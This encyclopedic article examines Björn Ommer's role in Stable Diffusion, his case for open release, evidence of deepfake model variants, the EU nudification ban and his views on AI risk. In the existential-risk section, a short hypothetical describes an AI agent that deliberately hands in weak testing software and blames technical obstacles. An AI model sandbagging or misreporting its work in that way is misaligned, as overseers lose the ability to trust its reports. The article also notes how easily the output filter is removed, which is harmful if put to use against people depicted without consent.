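# Björn Ommer on the risks of generative AI: deepfakes, misinformation and existential risk

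## Stable Diffusion and the harms its authors named

Björn Ommer is a computer scientist at LMU Munich, where he holds the chair of AI for Computer Vision and Digital Humanities / the Arts and heads the Computer Vision & Learning Group (CompVis). He has been the university's Chief AI Officer since October 2025 (LMU, 2025). He joined the Bavarian AI Council, which advises the state government, in January 2024 (MCML, *New Appointment to the Bavarian AI Council*, 2024) and co-chairs it (interview in LMU's *AI*, 2025).

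Ommer's group developed latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture. In August 2022 the program's makers published its code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that anyone could download, run and modify it. The same program can illustrate a children's book or produce a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording made or altered by AI that falsely shows a person doing or saying something, or an event taking place.

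Ommer has commented publicly on the dangers of generative AI only a few times, mostly in interviews. An early statement under his name is a short passage in the technical paper that introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion. Its argument depends on how little computing power the method needs to make pictures, so this section explains the method first.

### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to a training image in small steps until it resembles what Ommer, in LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023), called "the fuzz you saw when you unplugged an old TV set". A neural network then learns to estimate the noise in noisy images. Once its estimates are good enough, it can start from pure noise and subtract the estimated noise step by step until a new picture appears.

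The strongest diffusion models of 2021 needed a lot of computing power because they worked directly on pixels and processed the whole image at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time for such a model at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor. Producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on the newer A100. Much of that computation went into details no viewer notices. Ommer gives the example of a meadow, where nobody checks which way each blade of grass points.

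Latent diffusion therefore moves the work out of the pixels and into a compressed version of the image.

1. The researchers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to shrink images and restore them. Its first half, the encoder, turns a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. They add random noise to this small grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture survives.
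3. A second network receives the noisy grid and learns to estimate the noise.
4. Text steers the estimate. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers, and the second network weighs, at several of its layers, which parts of the caption matter for which parts of the picture.
5. To make a new picture, the program starts from a random grid, removes the estimated noise over many steps and passes the result once through the decoder, the autoencoder's other half, which restores the pixels.

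The training goal for the second network fits on one line:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

In this formula, zₜ is the compressed image after t steps of noise, y is the text, ε is the noise the researchers added and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared difference between ε and ε̂, averaged (the E) over images, noise and steps. The formula has no term for whether a picture is true or whether the person in it agreed to appear.

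Stable Diffusion's encoder represents a 512 × 512 pixel colour image with 48 times fewer values. The original image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 786,432 in total. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four values at each position, which leaves 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values.

The saving in computing time is smaller, since 48 is the reduction in numbers, not in operations. Rombach and colleagues measured it on inpainting, or filling in a masked part of an image. They compared a pixel-based model with several latent models that had the same number of parameters but worked on images shrunk by a factor of 4 on each side. The latent models were at least 2.7 times faster and scored at least 1.6 times better on FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones.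 Of the compression factors the group tried, from 1 (no compression) to 32, those between 4 and 16 worked best. At 32, too much of the image was lost for the decoder to restore.

An ordinary graphics card could run the result because the repeated steps now worked on a small grid and the networks were compact. CompVis gave 860 million parameters for the denoising network and 123 million for the text encoder. At the default precision of four bytes each, these take up just under 4 gigabytes. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, put the total memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Many gaming cards of the time had that much. Ommer recalled in the 2025 interview that the group had wanted people to be able to run the trained models locally, even on smartphones.

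Training the model from scratch remained far beyond what a home user could do. It took 256 A100 processors and about 150,000 processor-hours, or roughly 24 days of continuous running. But a person who has the weights does not need to repeat this. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, and the data can be pictures of one person. The fine-tuned model can then show that person in scenes that never took place.

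### Who did what

Three parties had a hand in Stable Diffusion, and how much one can ask of Ommer depends on which parts were his.

Five people developed the method. The project page for the conference version, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022), lists Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and Ommer at LMU and Heidelberg University, where the group worked until it moved to Munich in 2021. It lists the fifth author, Patrick Esser, at Runway, a company that builds tools for generating images and video. Rombach was Ommer's doctoral student, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Robin Rombach*, and worked with the start-up Stability AI to scale the method up into the models known as Stable Diffusion.

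Stability AI mainly contributed computing power. CompVis thanked the company for a "generous compute donation", and Stability AI reported in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* a month of training on its cluster of 4,000 A100 processors. The announcement credits Esser and Rombach with leading the project. They also wrote the model card and are named in the copyright line of the licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, dated 22 August 2022. Ommer's name appears in the model card only where it cites the paper.

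It is less clear who decided to publish the weights. LMU's 2023 portrait attributes the decision to "Ommer's team". After a trial with more than 10,000 testers, Stability AI announced the public release as its own. Both accounts can be true. Most likely the two parties decided jointly and neither could easily have gone ahead alone, although no document from the time records who made the final decision.

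In June 2023, a dispute over credit for Stable Diffusion became public. According to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), Ommer told Forbes that Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and had joined only later. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that the company had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator on the first release, alongside the LMU group and Runway. The two statements are compatible, because Ommer was speaking of the method, which the five authors had published in December 2021, and Mostaque of the trained model, which was released in August 2022. Forbes also accused Mostaque of issuing press releases that left out the program's origins, but the launch announcement names the researchers and their earlier paper.

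Ommer led the research that reduced the computing power needed to generate images. A wider group, led by his student and a Runway employee, built the trained model that people downloaded.

### The "Societal Impact" passage

Rombach and colleagues revised their paper in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion was released. The revised paper has four short paragraphs headed "Societal Impact" just before the conclusion.

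The first calls generative models for media "a double-edged sword". The authors write that these models have creative uses, and that methods like theirs, which lower the cost of training and running a model, could give more people access to the technology and "democratize its exploration". But they also write that it "becomes easier to create and disseminate manipulated data or spread misinformation and ...". They do not distinguish misinformation, which is false content whatever the intent, from disinformation, which is false content spread in order to deceive. They describe deepfakes as a common problem in this context that disproportionately affects women. They cite two earlier works for the point about women and offer no data of their own.

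In the second paragraph, added in the April revision between those on deepfakes and bias, the authors write that generative models can reveal their training data. They consider this "of great concern" when the data are sensitive or personal and were collected without explicit consent. How far the problem applied to diffusion models of images was "not yet fully understood". In August, Rombach and Esser gave a partial answer in the model card, reporting "some degree of memorization" of images that appear more than once in the training data, which had not been deduplicated. They did not give a rate.

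The third harm is bias, which deep learning systems tend to reproduce from their data or worsen. The authors leave open how far their two-stage method misrepresents the data. The model card is again more definite: the model's training captions were mostly English, and its output often defaults to white and western cultures. Ommer has returned to bias in later remarks. The fourth paragraph only cites another work for a fuller discussion of the ethics.

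In the first paragraph, the benefit and the harm both come from lower cost. It opens the technology to more people, and "it also means" that manipulation becomes easier. If that is right, nobody can improve the method in the intended direction without also making abuse cheaper. The paper's introduction gives "democratizing" image synthesis as the purpose of the work, so the harm is tied to that main aim rather than to a side effect that a later version might fix.

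The argument is incomplete, because cheap generation does not by itself give everyone access to a model. A company can run a cheap model on its own servers and refuse certain requests, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The misuse the authors describe therefore depends on both low cost and open release, and the passage covers only cost. Yet the authors list the publication of pretrained models among the paper's contributions, so they were already releasing models openly on a smaller scale when they wrote it.

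The passage contains no proposal for safeguards such as filtering the training data, marking generated pictures or limiting who may use the model. This is excusable in a technical paper on image synthesis. Some protections came with the weights in August, namely a licence that forbids certain uses and a filter for unwanted pictures. Stability AI noted that users could "readily" adjust the filter's settings. The model card also listed misuses, including impersonation without consent, sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it, and disinformation. Rombach and Esser took that list from the card of another image generator, DALL-E Mini. They also warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use" without further safety measures. That warning is probably the most serious sentence in the card, given the paper's earlier statement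 about women and deepfakes.

Ommer is the last of the paper's five authors, and Rombach and Blattmann are equal first authors. Nothing in the paper shows who drafted the passage on society. As a co-author, Ommer can fairly be held to it, but it would be wrong to quote it as his personal view or to infer his priorities from the order of its paragraphs. By April 2022 he had put his name to warnings about deepfakes, misinformation, leaked training data and bias, so he could not later have said that these harms took him by surprise.

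### The press release of September 2022

On 1 September 2022, ten days after the date on the licence, LMU presented the model to the general public in a press release, *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022). The release contains none of these warnings and does not mention deepfakes, misinformation, personal data, bias or Runway. It names the licence but does not say that the licence prohibits anything.

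The paper presented the model's accessibility as both a benefit and a risk, but LMU presents it only as a benefit. LMU stresses that the model is free and needs no supercomputer, and Ommer is quoted as saying that it "removes a barrier to ordinary people expressing their creativity". The researchers expected such tools to change image-making as deeply as word processing had changed writing. Ommer also compared the model to students in an old master's workshop, who learn a style and then produce new work in it. The comparison suits most of what the model does, but fits poorly with the memorized images that Rombach and Esser had reported in the model card.

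The lack of a warning in LMU's press release does not show that Ommer had changed his mind. Press offices write to announce successes, and he may have spoken about risks without LMU printing it. Specialists could read the warning in the paper, and anyone who downloaded the model could find a longer one in its model card. People who learned of Stable Diffusion from the university, and who might one day find their own faces in its images, got only the good news, although the release ended with a reference to the paper, where the warning is on the ninth page.

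## The case for open release and who answers for misuse

Ommer explained in 2023 why his group had published Stable Diffusion. He did so in an April interview for re:publica (a yearly Berlin conference on digital society), a July portrait in LMU's research magazine and a November interview with LMU. He had by then put his name to a paper that warned of deepfakes and misinformation, so he needed to show that release was right despite those dangers. He gave four reasons: the pictures were not yet convincing, secrecy would have left the technology to a few companies, the public needed to see what was coming, and development would have continued anyway.

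### Timing

In re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (2023), Ommer said that in 2022 the technology was not yet good enough for its pictures to be "commonly considered as 'real'", so it seemed the right moment to open up the research. This makes some sense, because people who see crude fakes first have time to learn that better ones are coming.

But the argument is based on a model's quality at release, which can change. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can train them further. Ommer expected people to do so. He told LMU in July that quality benefits hugely when "as many smart minds as possible" build on open code. If he is right, that work will also improve the fakes people make with the model.

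The period of unconvincing pictures was also short. According to LMU's July portrait, Boris Eldagsen had won a prestigious photography competition with "Pseudomnesia", an AI-generated picture of two women, and the jury did not know that a computer had made it. This was less than a year after Stable Diffusion's release. LMU does not name the generator, so the case is not evidence about Stable Diffusion in particular, and a prize-winning picture is hardly typical of what users got.

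The argument also covers only harm that depends on people believing a picture, as with fake news. A sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the low quality of the early pictures offered limited protection against that harm.

### Concentration

Ommer's second argument concerns the power of large tech companies. In the summer of 2023, Google and Meta kept their image generators to themselves, and OpenAI let the public use DALL-E 2 without releasing the model. LMU's magazine reported that the companies justified this mainly by the risk of pornography and fake news. Ommer answered that, taken further, this logic would leave "only a small handful of tech companies" able to do such research in future. He asked where research and its uses were headed if a few firms had the computers, the knowledge and the algorithms.

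He gave more detail in the November 2023 LMU interview, *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms*. He said the big companies had become gatekeepers who decide who may use their technology. He gave the example of a doctor who can only make an AI-supported diagnosis on a large company's computers, and so has to hand over patient data and comes to depend on that company's computing power. Ommer compared this dependence to Germany's reliance on a single foreign energy supplier. Users can fine-tune an open model on their own data without sharing it.

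This is the best of the four arguments, and the one Ommer has kept up longest. The announcement of his 2025 talk, re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Björn Ommer*, again concerns sovereignty and generative AI as a "common good". But the argument establishes only that secrecy does harm, not that misuse does less, and in the 2023 texts Ommer never compares the two. The two harms also fall on different people. A hospital gains independence from an open model, while a woman whose photographs someone has fed into it gains nothing.

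The hospital would not need a public release, either, because a developer could give it the weights under a contract that obliges it to keep them secure. Ommer could reply that somebody would still decide who gets access, which is the gatekeeping he objects to. That reply is stronger if the decision rests with a company that has products to protect than if it rests with a university or a public body.

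Ommer most values users' ability to adapt a model privately, on their own data, but that privacy also hides misuse from the developer. A teenager can adapt a model to pictures of a classmate with the same technique a hospital uses to adapt one to its scans, and it is hard to give the hospital privacy without giving it to the teenager too.

Open release also does not remove the dependence on big computers. Stable Diffusion needed a cluster donated by a company. Ommer conceded the point in November, calling it "the crux of the matter", and asked for a central computing infrastructure in Germany.

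### Awareness and inevitability

Ommer made his other two arguments in the April interview. One was that publishing the model would "raise awareness of its uses and potential consequences among the general public". It probably did, because millions of people could try the technology for themselves, and it is easier to distrust pictures after making a few convincing ones.

But the public does not need the weights to see what a generator can do. A website where anyone can type in a description shows this just as well, and its operator can still refuse requests. LMU's own magazine named DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, neither of them an open model, as the "hot names in the field". Open weights mainly help researchers, who can examine the model for bias or memorized pictures. If the release was meant partly to raise awareness, the developers should also have told the public plainly about the dangers.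 LMU had not done so in its press release of September 2022.

The last argument is that development "is taking place worldwide and will therefore hardly stop". Ommer concluded from this that society needs a broad discussion of how it wants to use generative AI, "and how not". In November he repeated that there was "no stopping" the evolution of AI, this time to argue that Germany should build data centres quickly.

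Ommer may well be right that nobody could have stopped image generators, but developers' decisions still affect how soon abuse becomes easy and how much work it takes. A developer can choose whether to remove adult pictures from the training data, whom to give the weights to first, and how long to test.

The inevitability argument is also hard to reconcile with the concentration argument. If others would soon have published an equally good model, Ommer's group did little harm by going first, but it also did little to save the field from a monopoly. If a few companies would otherwise have kept the technology to themselves, the release made a real difference, including for abusers. It is therefore difficult for Ommer to claim both a large benefit and a small responsibility for the same release.

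### Evidence on misuse

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) provide the best count of what people have built on open image models. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where users share models, for variants fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They worked from the models' names, descriptions, tags and download figures, and generated no pictures for ethical reasons.

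Researchers collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Women are depicted in 97 of the hundred most downloaded models. Not everyone depicted is famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

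Four in five of these models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, which users can share as a separate file. According to guides and model descriptions that the researchers read, 20 pictures of a person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to train one.

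The researchers did not break down the total of 34,439 by base model, so it cannot all be attributed to Stable Diffusion. For a second count, they searched both websites for text-to-image variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. Flux is a newer open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They left out rarely downloaded variants and, on Civitai, everything except LoRA files, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

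| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Of these, depicting women | 773 | 1,233 |
| Downloads of these on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

The 810 variants are the most reliable count for Stable Diffusion, but the figure is surely too low. It leaves out models without the program's name in their title, rarely used models and models that people never shared. Many of the "Celebrity" models uploaded before August 2024 probably also build on Stable Diffusion, since Flux did not yet exist and Stable Diffusion was the best-known open family. But "Stable Diffusion" here covers a series of models, including later ones from Stability AI, so not all of the 810 derive from the August 2022 weights, and even fewer result from decisions Ommer made.

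The figures count against his timing argument. Whatever the image quality had been in 2022, the researchers found that many of the variants they looked at came with sample pictures "almost indistinguishable from natural photographs". When the study was written, over two years after Stable Diffusion's first release, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

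Flux, a better model from another developer, gives the inevitability argument some support. Within five months of its release, deepfake variants of it had nearly as many downloads on Civitai as those of Stable Diffusion. But Flux was also released openly, and Hawkins and colleagues note that deepfakes are often harder to make with closed models, whose operators can filter the output. The comparison therefore shows that one open model can replace another, but not that abuse would have grown as fast if all the leading developers had withheld their weights.

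The evidence of sexual use is strong but indirect. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and some descriptions mention training on explicit material. Download counts don't measure what kind of pictures users made or how many. A downloaded model may produce any number of pictures or never be used.

The study barely measures misinformation. The hundred most popular models were mostly devoted to actresses, musicians, adult performers and internet personalities, and none to a politician. This suggests people who seek out such models mainly want something other than political fakes. It is weak evidence about elections, however, because a general model may already know a famous politician's face, and because a single successful fake can matter more than many that go unnoticed.

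### The licence and the filter

In his three texts of 2023, Ommer does not say what a developer owes to people harmed by others' use of a released model. He leaves the question of good and bad uses to society as a whole. In the release itself, the closest thing to an answer is the licence, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M, which is not in Ommer's name.

The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, subject to a list of forbidden uses. Users may not break the law with it, exploit minors, spread verifiably false content in order to harm others, or defame and harass people. They may not use it for medical advice or to interpret medical results, so Ommer's hospital would have needed a different model. The list has no clause on deepfakes or on the consent of the person depicted, so a sexual deepfake would be forbidden only if it counted as harassment or was illegal where it was made.

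The licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to include the same restrictions in their terms and point them out to the next user. A fine-tuned variant on Civitai should therefore have the same prohibitions as the original. The licence also makes users accountable for the images they generate.

In practice, the licensors would first have to find the offender, but someone who runs the model at home sends them no data and need not give a name. The victim is usually not a party to the licence, so she has to rely on criminal law, privacy law or the goodwill of a website's operators. The licensors reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but they cannot reach a copy on somebody's own computer.

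The filter fails for a similar reason. It is a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. The model works just as well without it, so a user who can edit a few lines of code can remove the filter.

Researchers soon tried to build the protection into the image generation process itself. Safe latent diffusion, which a team based in Darmstadt presented in 2023, steers the picture away from unwanted content while noise is being removed, instead of checking the finished picture. At each step, the network also estimates the noise for a text that describes such content, and the program pushes the picture in the opposite direction. In the team's tests with prompts on subjects such as nudity and violence, the method suppressed much of the inappropriate content without further training and without making the pictures worse overall. It helps users avoid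 such pictures, but anyone who wants them can still make them, because the extra step also runs on the user's computer and is optional.

Cleaning the training data goes further, since a network trained on few images of naked bodies is worse at generating them. But Hawkins and colleagues expect this to offer only limited protection, because users can fine-tune the network on the missing images.

They see more promise in the websites that distribute the variants, where a fairly small group uploads many of them. All the "Celebrity" models on Civitai came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it shows, yet the researchers found 197 deepfake variants there. Civitai's rules were looser and mainly concerned the sample pictures. But Civitai did act on child abuse. It reported blocking 400 attempted uploads,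 and the researchers found no model made for photorealistic pictures of minors. Enforcement seems to work when a website's operators are committed to it. Hugging Face had not made much progress by July 2026, when a European watchdog found that seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman on a plain request, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

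### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

European law now addresses part of what Ommer's remarks leave out. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a ban on child sexual abuse material and on AI-generated sexual and intimate content without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Parliament and the member states had added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in July.

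The duty falls first on providers, the people or companies that put an AI system on the market. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

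The second case matters for general image generators. A provider can no longer blame the user's bad intentions if they were predictable. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. It also requires providers to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A filter that users can switch off in the settings would probably not be enough.

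For open models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a line of code hardly seems significant. Fine-tuning on 20 photographs is harder to classify, since it changes what the model can do but takes only 15 minutes. The preamble makes some allowance for open-source releases in correcting misuse afterwards, presumably because their publishers cannot repair copies that others hold. That makes precautions before release more important, and Ommer said nothing about those in 2023.

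Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital-rights site, points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open source does not apply to banned practices. He thinks the ban can cover a person who turns a model such as Stable Diffusion into a finished tool for undressing people, but he considers it an open question whether it also covers someone who distributes only the weights.

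The regulation also prohibits "deployers" from using any AI system to make such material, even a lawful system with good safeguards. Alexandersson takes this to include private individuals, but that is doubtful because the AI Act of 2024 excluded personal, non-professional use from its definition of deployers. A teenager who makes such material at home may therefore fall under national criminal law instead.

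The ban does not cover political fakes without nudity, for which the AI Act relies on labelling. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period also ended on 2 December, so providers of older generators must now mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Someone using a downloaded model may be able to remove the mark.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. Civitai and Hugging Face were not on that list. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest "nudifier"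 websites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

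## Existential risk claims and the nearer dangers Ommer names

Existential risk from AI means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Ommer is not known to have said publicly how likely he thinks this is. He came closest in September 2026, when he spoke to the German news channel n-tv about the debate on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured on n-tv* (2026) devotes half a sentence to his point that human misuse is "the most tangible risk today". MCML is a Munich centre for machine learning where Ommer is a principal investigator.

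That wording, which may be a press officer's, is consistent with the views of both someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy and someone who expects it in ten years and fears it. A risk can be the most tangible one because it is already doing harm, even if another is less certain but far worse.

### The letters of 2023

The debate reached the general public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in an open letter for developers to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization". At the end of May the Center for AI Safety called in a one-sentence statement for the world to take the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Some 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and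 Anthropic, according to Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023).

Ommer is not known to have commented on either text, though he gave interviews soon after both. re:publica published its interview with him about four weeks after the pause letter. Asked a general question there about what society should discuss, he said that development would hardly stop. This sounds like doubt that a pause could work, but he could have doubted that and still wanted one. In June he spoke to Manager Magazin, a German business monthly. MCML's *Björn Ommer on the Future of AI in Europe* (2023) lists the topics as OpenAI, computing power, Europe's place in AI and the effect on jobs.

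According to 1E9's *Keynote von Björn Ommer*, the abstract of a keynote he gave that year at the Festival der Zukunft promised to "debunk some of the currently circulating myths" about generative AI. The abstract does not name the myths, so it is not evidence that he rejects warnings of human extinction. He may have meant those warnings, or equally the belief that image generators paste together pieces of their training pictures, which he had been correcting for months.

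Descriptions of Ommer's later appearances also leave unclear whether he discussed extinction. On the ZDF programme NANO Talk in September 2025, he discussed what AI essentially is and what it means for society and ethics, according to MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured on ZDF NANO Talk* (2025). At the 2025 conference of DLD, a Munich technology forum, he said transatlantic shipping lines lost their business to the jet engine because they thought of themselves as shipping companies rather than transport companies. He returned in 2026 for a conversation with the sociologist Armin Nassehi, which DLD (2026) titled *When AI Moves Faster Than Society*. Interviewers have mostly asked Ommer about image generation, business and Germany's prospects, so his silence on extinction may reflect their questions as much as his views.

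### A machine that is "not self-determining"

One remark by Ommer does sound like a reply to fears of superintelligence. In July 2023 he told LMU, "Artificial intelligence will not push us off our throne."

Ommer was talking about art. The portrait's writer had recalled how Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each humbled humanity, and wondered whether people would next have to stop thinking of creativity as theirs alone. Ommer answered by citing the artist Joseph Beuys, who had said that the human being is the real artist because only humans determine themselves. Ommer agreed, and added that he would like "a machine that does what I say, but that is not self-determining".

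Ommer seems to reason that real creativity needs self-determination, which machines lack, so human creativity is safe however good machines' pictures become. This argument is about who counts as an artist and has little to do with power. A program that nobody would call an artist could still do great damage, and people could remain the only creative beings in a world they no longer controlled.

Ommer's description of the machine is also a wish, and he gave no reason to think that developers will build it. Stable Diffusion comes close, since the user types a description and the program makes a picture and stops. But the industry has moved towards agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps with little supervision. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) reported in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) that an international panel led by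 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found that agents are becoming more autonomous. An agent can be hard to direct even without a will of its own, because the more steps it takes alone, the more it has to fill in what the user never specified.

It may also be hard to tell whether an agent is following instructions. Suppose a company asks one to write software for testing another model. An open refusal would be obvious, but if the agent deliberately hands in weak work and blames technical obstacles, the company may assume it lacked the ability and never find out that it disobeyed.

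Obedience also has a drawback, because a machine that follows its users' instructions will follow those of abusive users too. Stable Diffusion does this once someone has removed its filter.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, also wants machines that stay under control, but he sees this as something engineers have to achieve. Ommer has not said how to achieve it. In his interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell objected to the word "sceptic". He sees it as a compliment to AI to say that it could become powerful enough to be a threat unless people develop it properly, and he pointed out that nobody calls an engineer who keeps reactors from exploding a sceptic of nuclear energy. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, already ended with a chapter on what happens if AI research succeeds, although the danger seemed very remote to him then.

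### Scaling and emergence

Ommer's views on scaling are also relevant to superintelligence, although he did not offer them for that purpose. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and parameters. Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that scaling will continue to work. If it had stopped working, that would be one reason to think superintelligence is far off.

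In November 2023 Ommer told LMU that models "are no longer getting more intelligent simply by being scaled up". Around the same time, in remarks that appear in DLD's *AI Trends to Watch in 2024*, he said that progress until then had come mostly from making language models larger. He wanted smaller models because he feared that only a few companies could afford the large ones.

Two years later he told LMU that "real intelligence does not come about by just scaling ever higher". He mentioned the expense, the shortage of genuinely new data and the lawsuits from publishers whose material AI companies had used without paying. These are good reasons to expect companies to have trouble scaling further, but they do not show that a much larger model would be no more intelligent if somebody found the money and data to build it.

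Researchers can test the 2023 claim by training the same kind of model at several sizes and seeing whether the largest is still better. The 2025 claim is harder to refute because Ommer does not define "real intelligence" and no leading company has ever relied on scaling alone.

Bengio's panel found in its 2026 report that AI capabilities had continued to increase, according to DFKI. Ommer had said in 2023 that size alone no longer brought gains, not that AI would stop improving, so better test scores cannot show whether he was right.

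A simplified model makes the problem clear. Let C be the computing power that goes into training and M the efficiency of the methods, so that doubling M has the same effect as doubling C. Suppose a model's score S on some set of tests rises by a fixed amount b whenever the product of the two grows tenfold:

S = a + b · log₁₀(C × M)

Here a is the starting level. If the product grows twelvefold in a year, the score rises by b · log₁₀(12), or about 1.08b. The rise is the same whether a company uses twelve times the computing power with its old methods or three times the computing power with methods four times as efficient. An observer who sees only S cannot tell these cases apart. Researchers would have to hold one factor constant, for example by training one model with the old method and one with the new, using equal computing power.

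Even then, scale and method are hard to separate. A model that reasons at length before answering uses a newer method, but it also uses more computing power for each answer.

Falling costs are also hard to interpret. A small model that matches an older, much larger one seems to support Ommer's call for systems that do more with less, but developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so somebody has to build the large model first. Ommer made much the same point in 2023, saying that large models had been "indispensable" at the beginning and could then be adapted to particular uses and made smaller.

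If Ommer is right that better methods matter more than size, this is not obviously reassuring. A government can find a giant data centre more easily than a clever training method. Cheap models also reach more people, including those who want to misuse them.

Ommer does not think today's AI is feeble. In *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, Lüber (2026) asked him in May about the description of chatbots as "stochastic parrots", programs that merely guess the next word. Ommer found it "a bit too simplistic", like saying that playing the piano only means pressing the right keys at the right time. He had observed "a certain degree of emergence" in image and language models. Emergence usually means that abilities appear in a system without anyone building them in individually. His evidence was that a model gives more differentiated answers when it has more context, and that it makes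 connections.

That example is rather weak, since a very good next-word guesser would also use context. An article in FAZ (2025), which Ommer's group keeps on its website, gives a better one, in which an AI had learned that objects cast shadows on one another and could apply this to objects that were new to it. This shows that a model can learn a general pattern without copying a particular picture, but not how far such learning goes.

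Ommer also told Lüber that large language models "benefit from being fed more and more data". Six months earlier he had told LMU that "more of the same will not help". Perhaps he meant new data in one case and repetitive data in the other. In the LMU interview he also said that most people "have no idea how large the development really is", and he expected intelligence to become a commodity that everyone can afford. Given these views, he is unlikely to dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that AI is insignificant.

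### The dangers he does name

Ommer is more specific about harms that are already here. In November 2025 LMU asked him whether personalized AI could fragment society. He noted that users can already choose a chatbot's personality, and that it keeps adapting to them when its memory function is on. "When should it contradict the user", he asked, "or at least introduce other opinions?" He thought these questions were old, and said AI was becoming "a magnifying glass for problems that already exist" and revealing work that society had neglected, for instance on social networks.

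The comparison fits many harms. Men humiliated women with pictures long before image generators existed, and social networks showed people what they wanted to see before chatbots did. But enlarging a problem can change its nature. Forging a convincing picture used to take skill and time, which protected most people who were not famous. The comparison also places the origin of the trouble in society, which makes a developer's part in it easy to overlook. And it doesn't cover a system that goes wrong in a way nobody intended, since that would not be an old problem made larger.

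According to MCML, he returned to agreeable chatbots in October 2026, arguing in the newspaper WELT that an AI that always agrees with its users can be risky. A user with a false belief about a medicine, for example, needs to be corrected, but such an AI would agree. This complicates his earlier wish for a machine that does what he says, since obedience alone is clearly not enough for him. The two views are compatible, because a good assistant can carry out an instruction and still tell the user that it rests on a mistake.

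Ommer and his co-authors had already discussed bias in their 2022 paper. According to MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in WELT* (2025), he also says that no system can be fully neutral, because training data always reflect the imbalances of the real world, and that developers can correct too much as well as too little. An image generator that draws nearly every judge as a man reproduces a past imbalance, but one forced to show an even mix on every request will draw a court of 1850 wrongly. Ommer therefore wants people to keep oversight in critical areas such as law and ethics. That is sensible, but it helps only if those people have the time and knowledge to question the system's output.

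In June 2026, Ommer commented on AI errors in science for Tagesschau, the news service of the German public broadcaster ARD. Language models sometimes invent references, which follow such a regular pattern of names, year and title that a model can easily produce one for a paper that doesn't exist. Ommer says in MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Tagesschau on AI Hallucinations* (2026) that researchers remain responsible for what they publish, even when AI helped them write it, because science depends on people being able to rely on one another's information.

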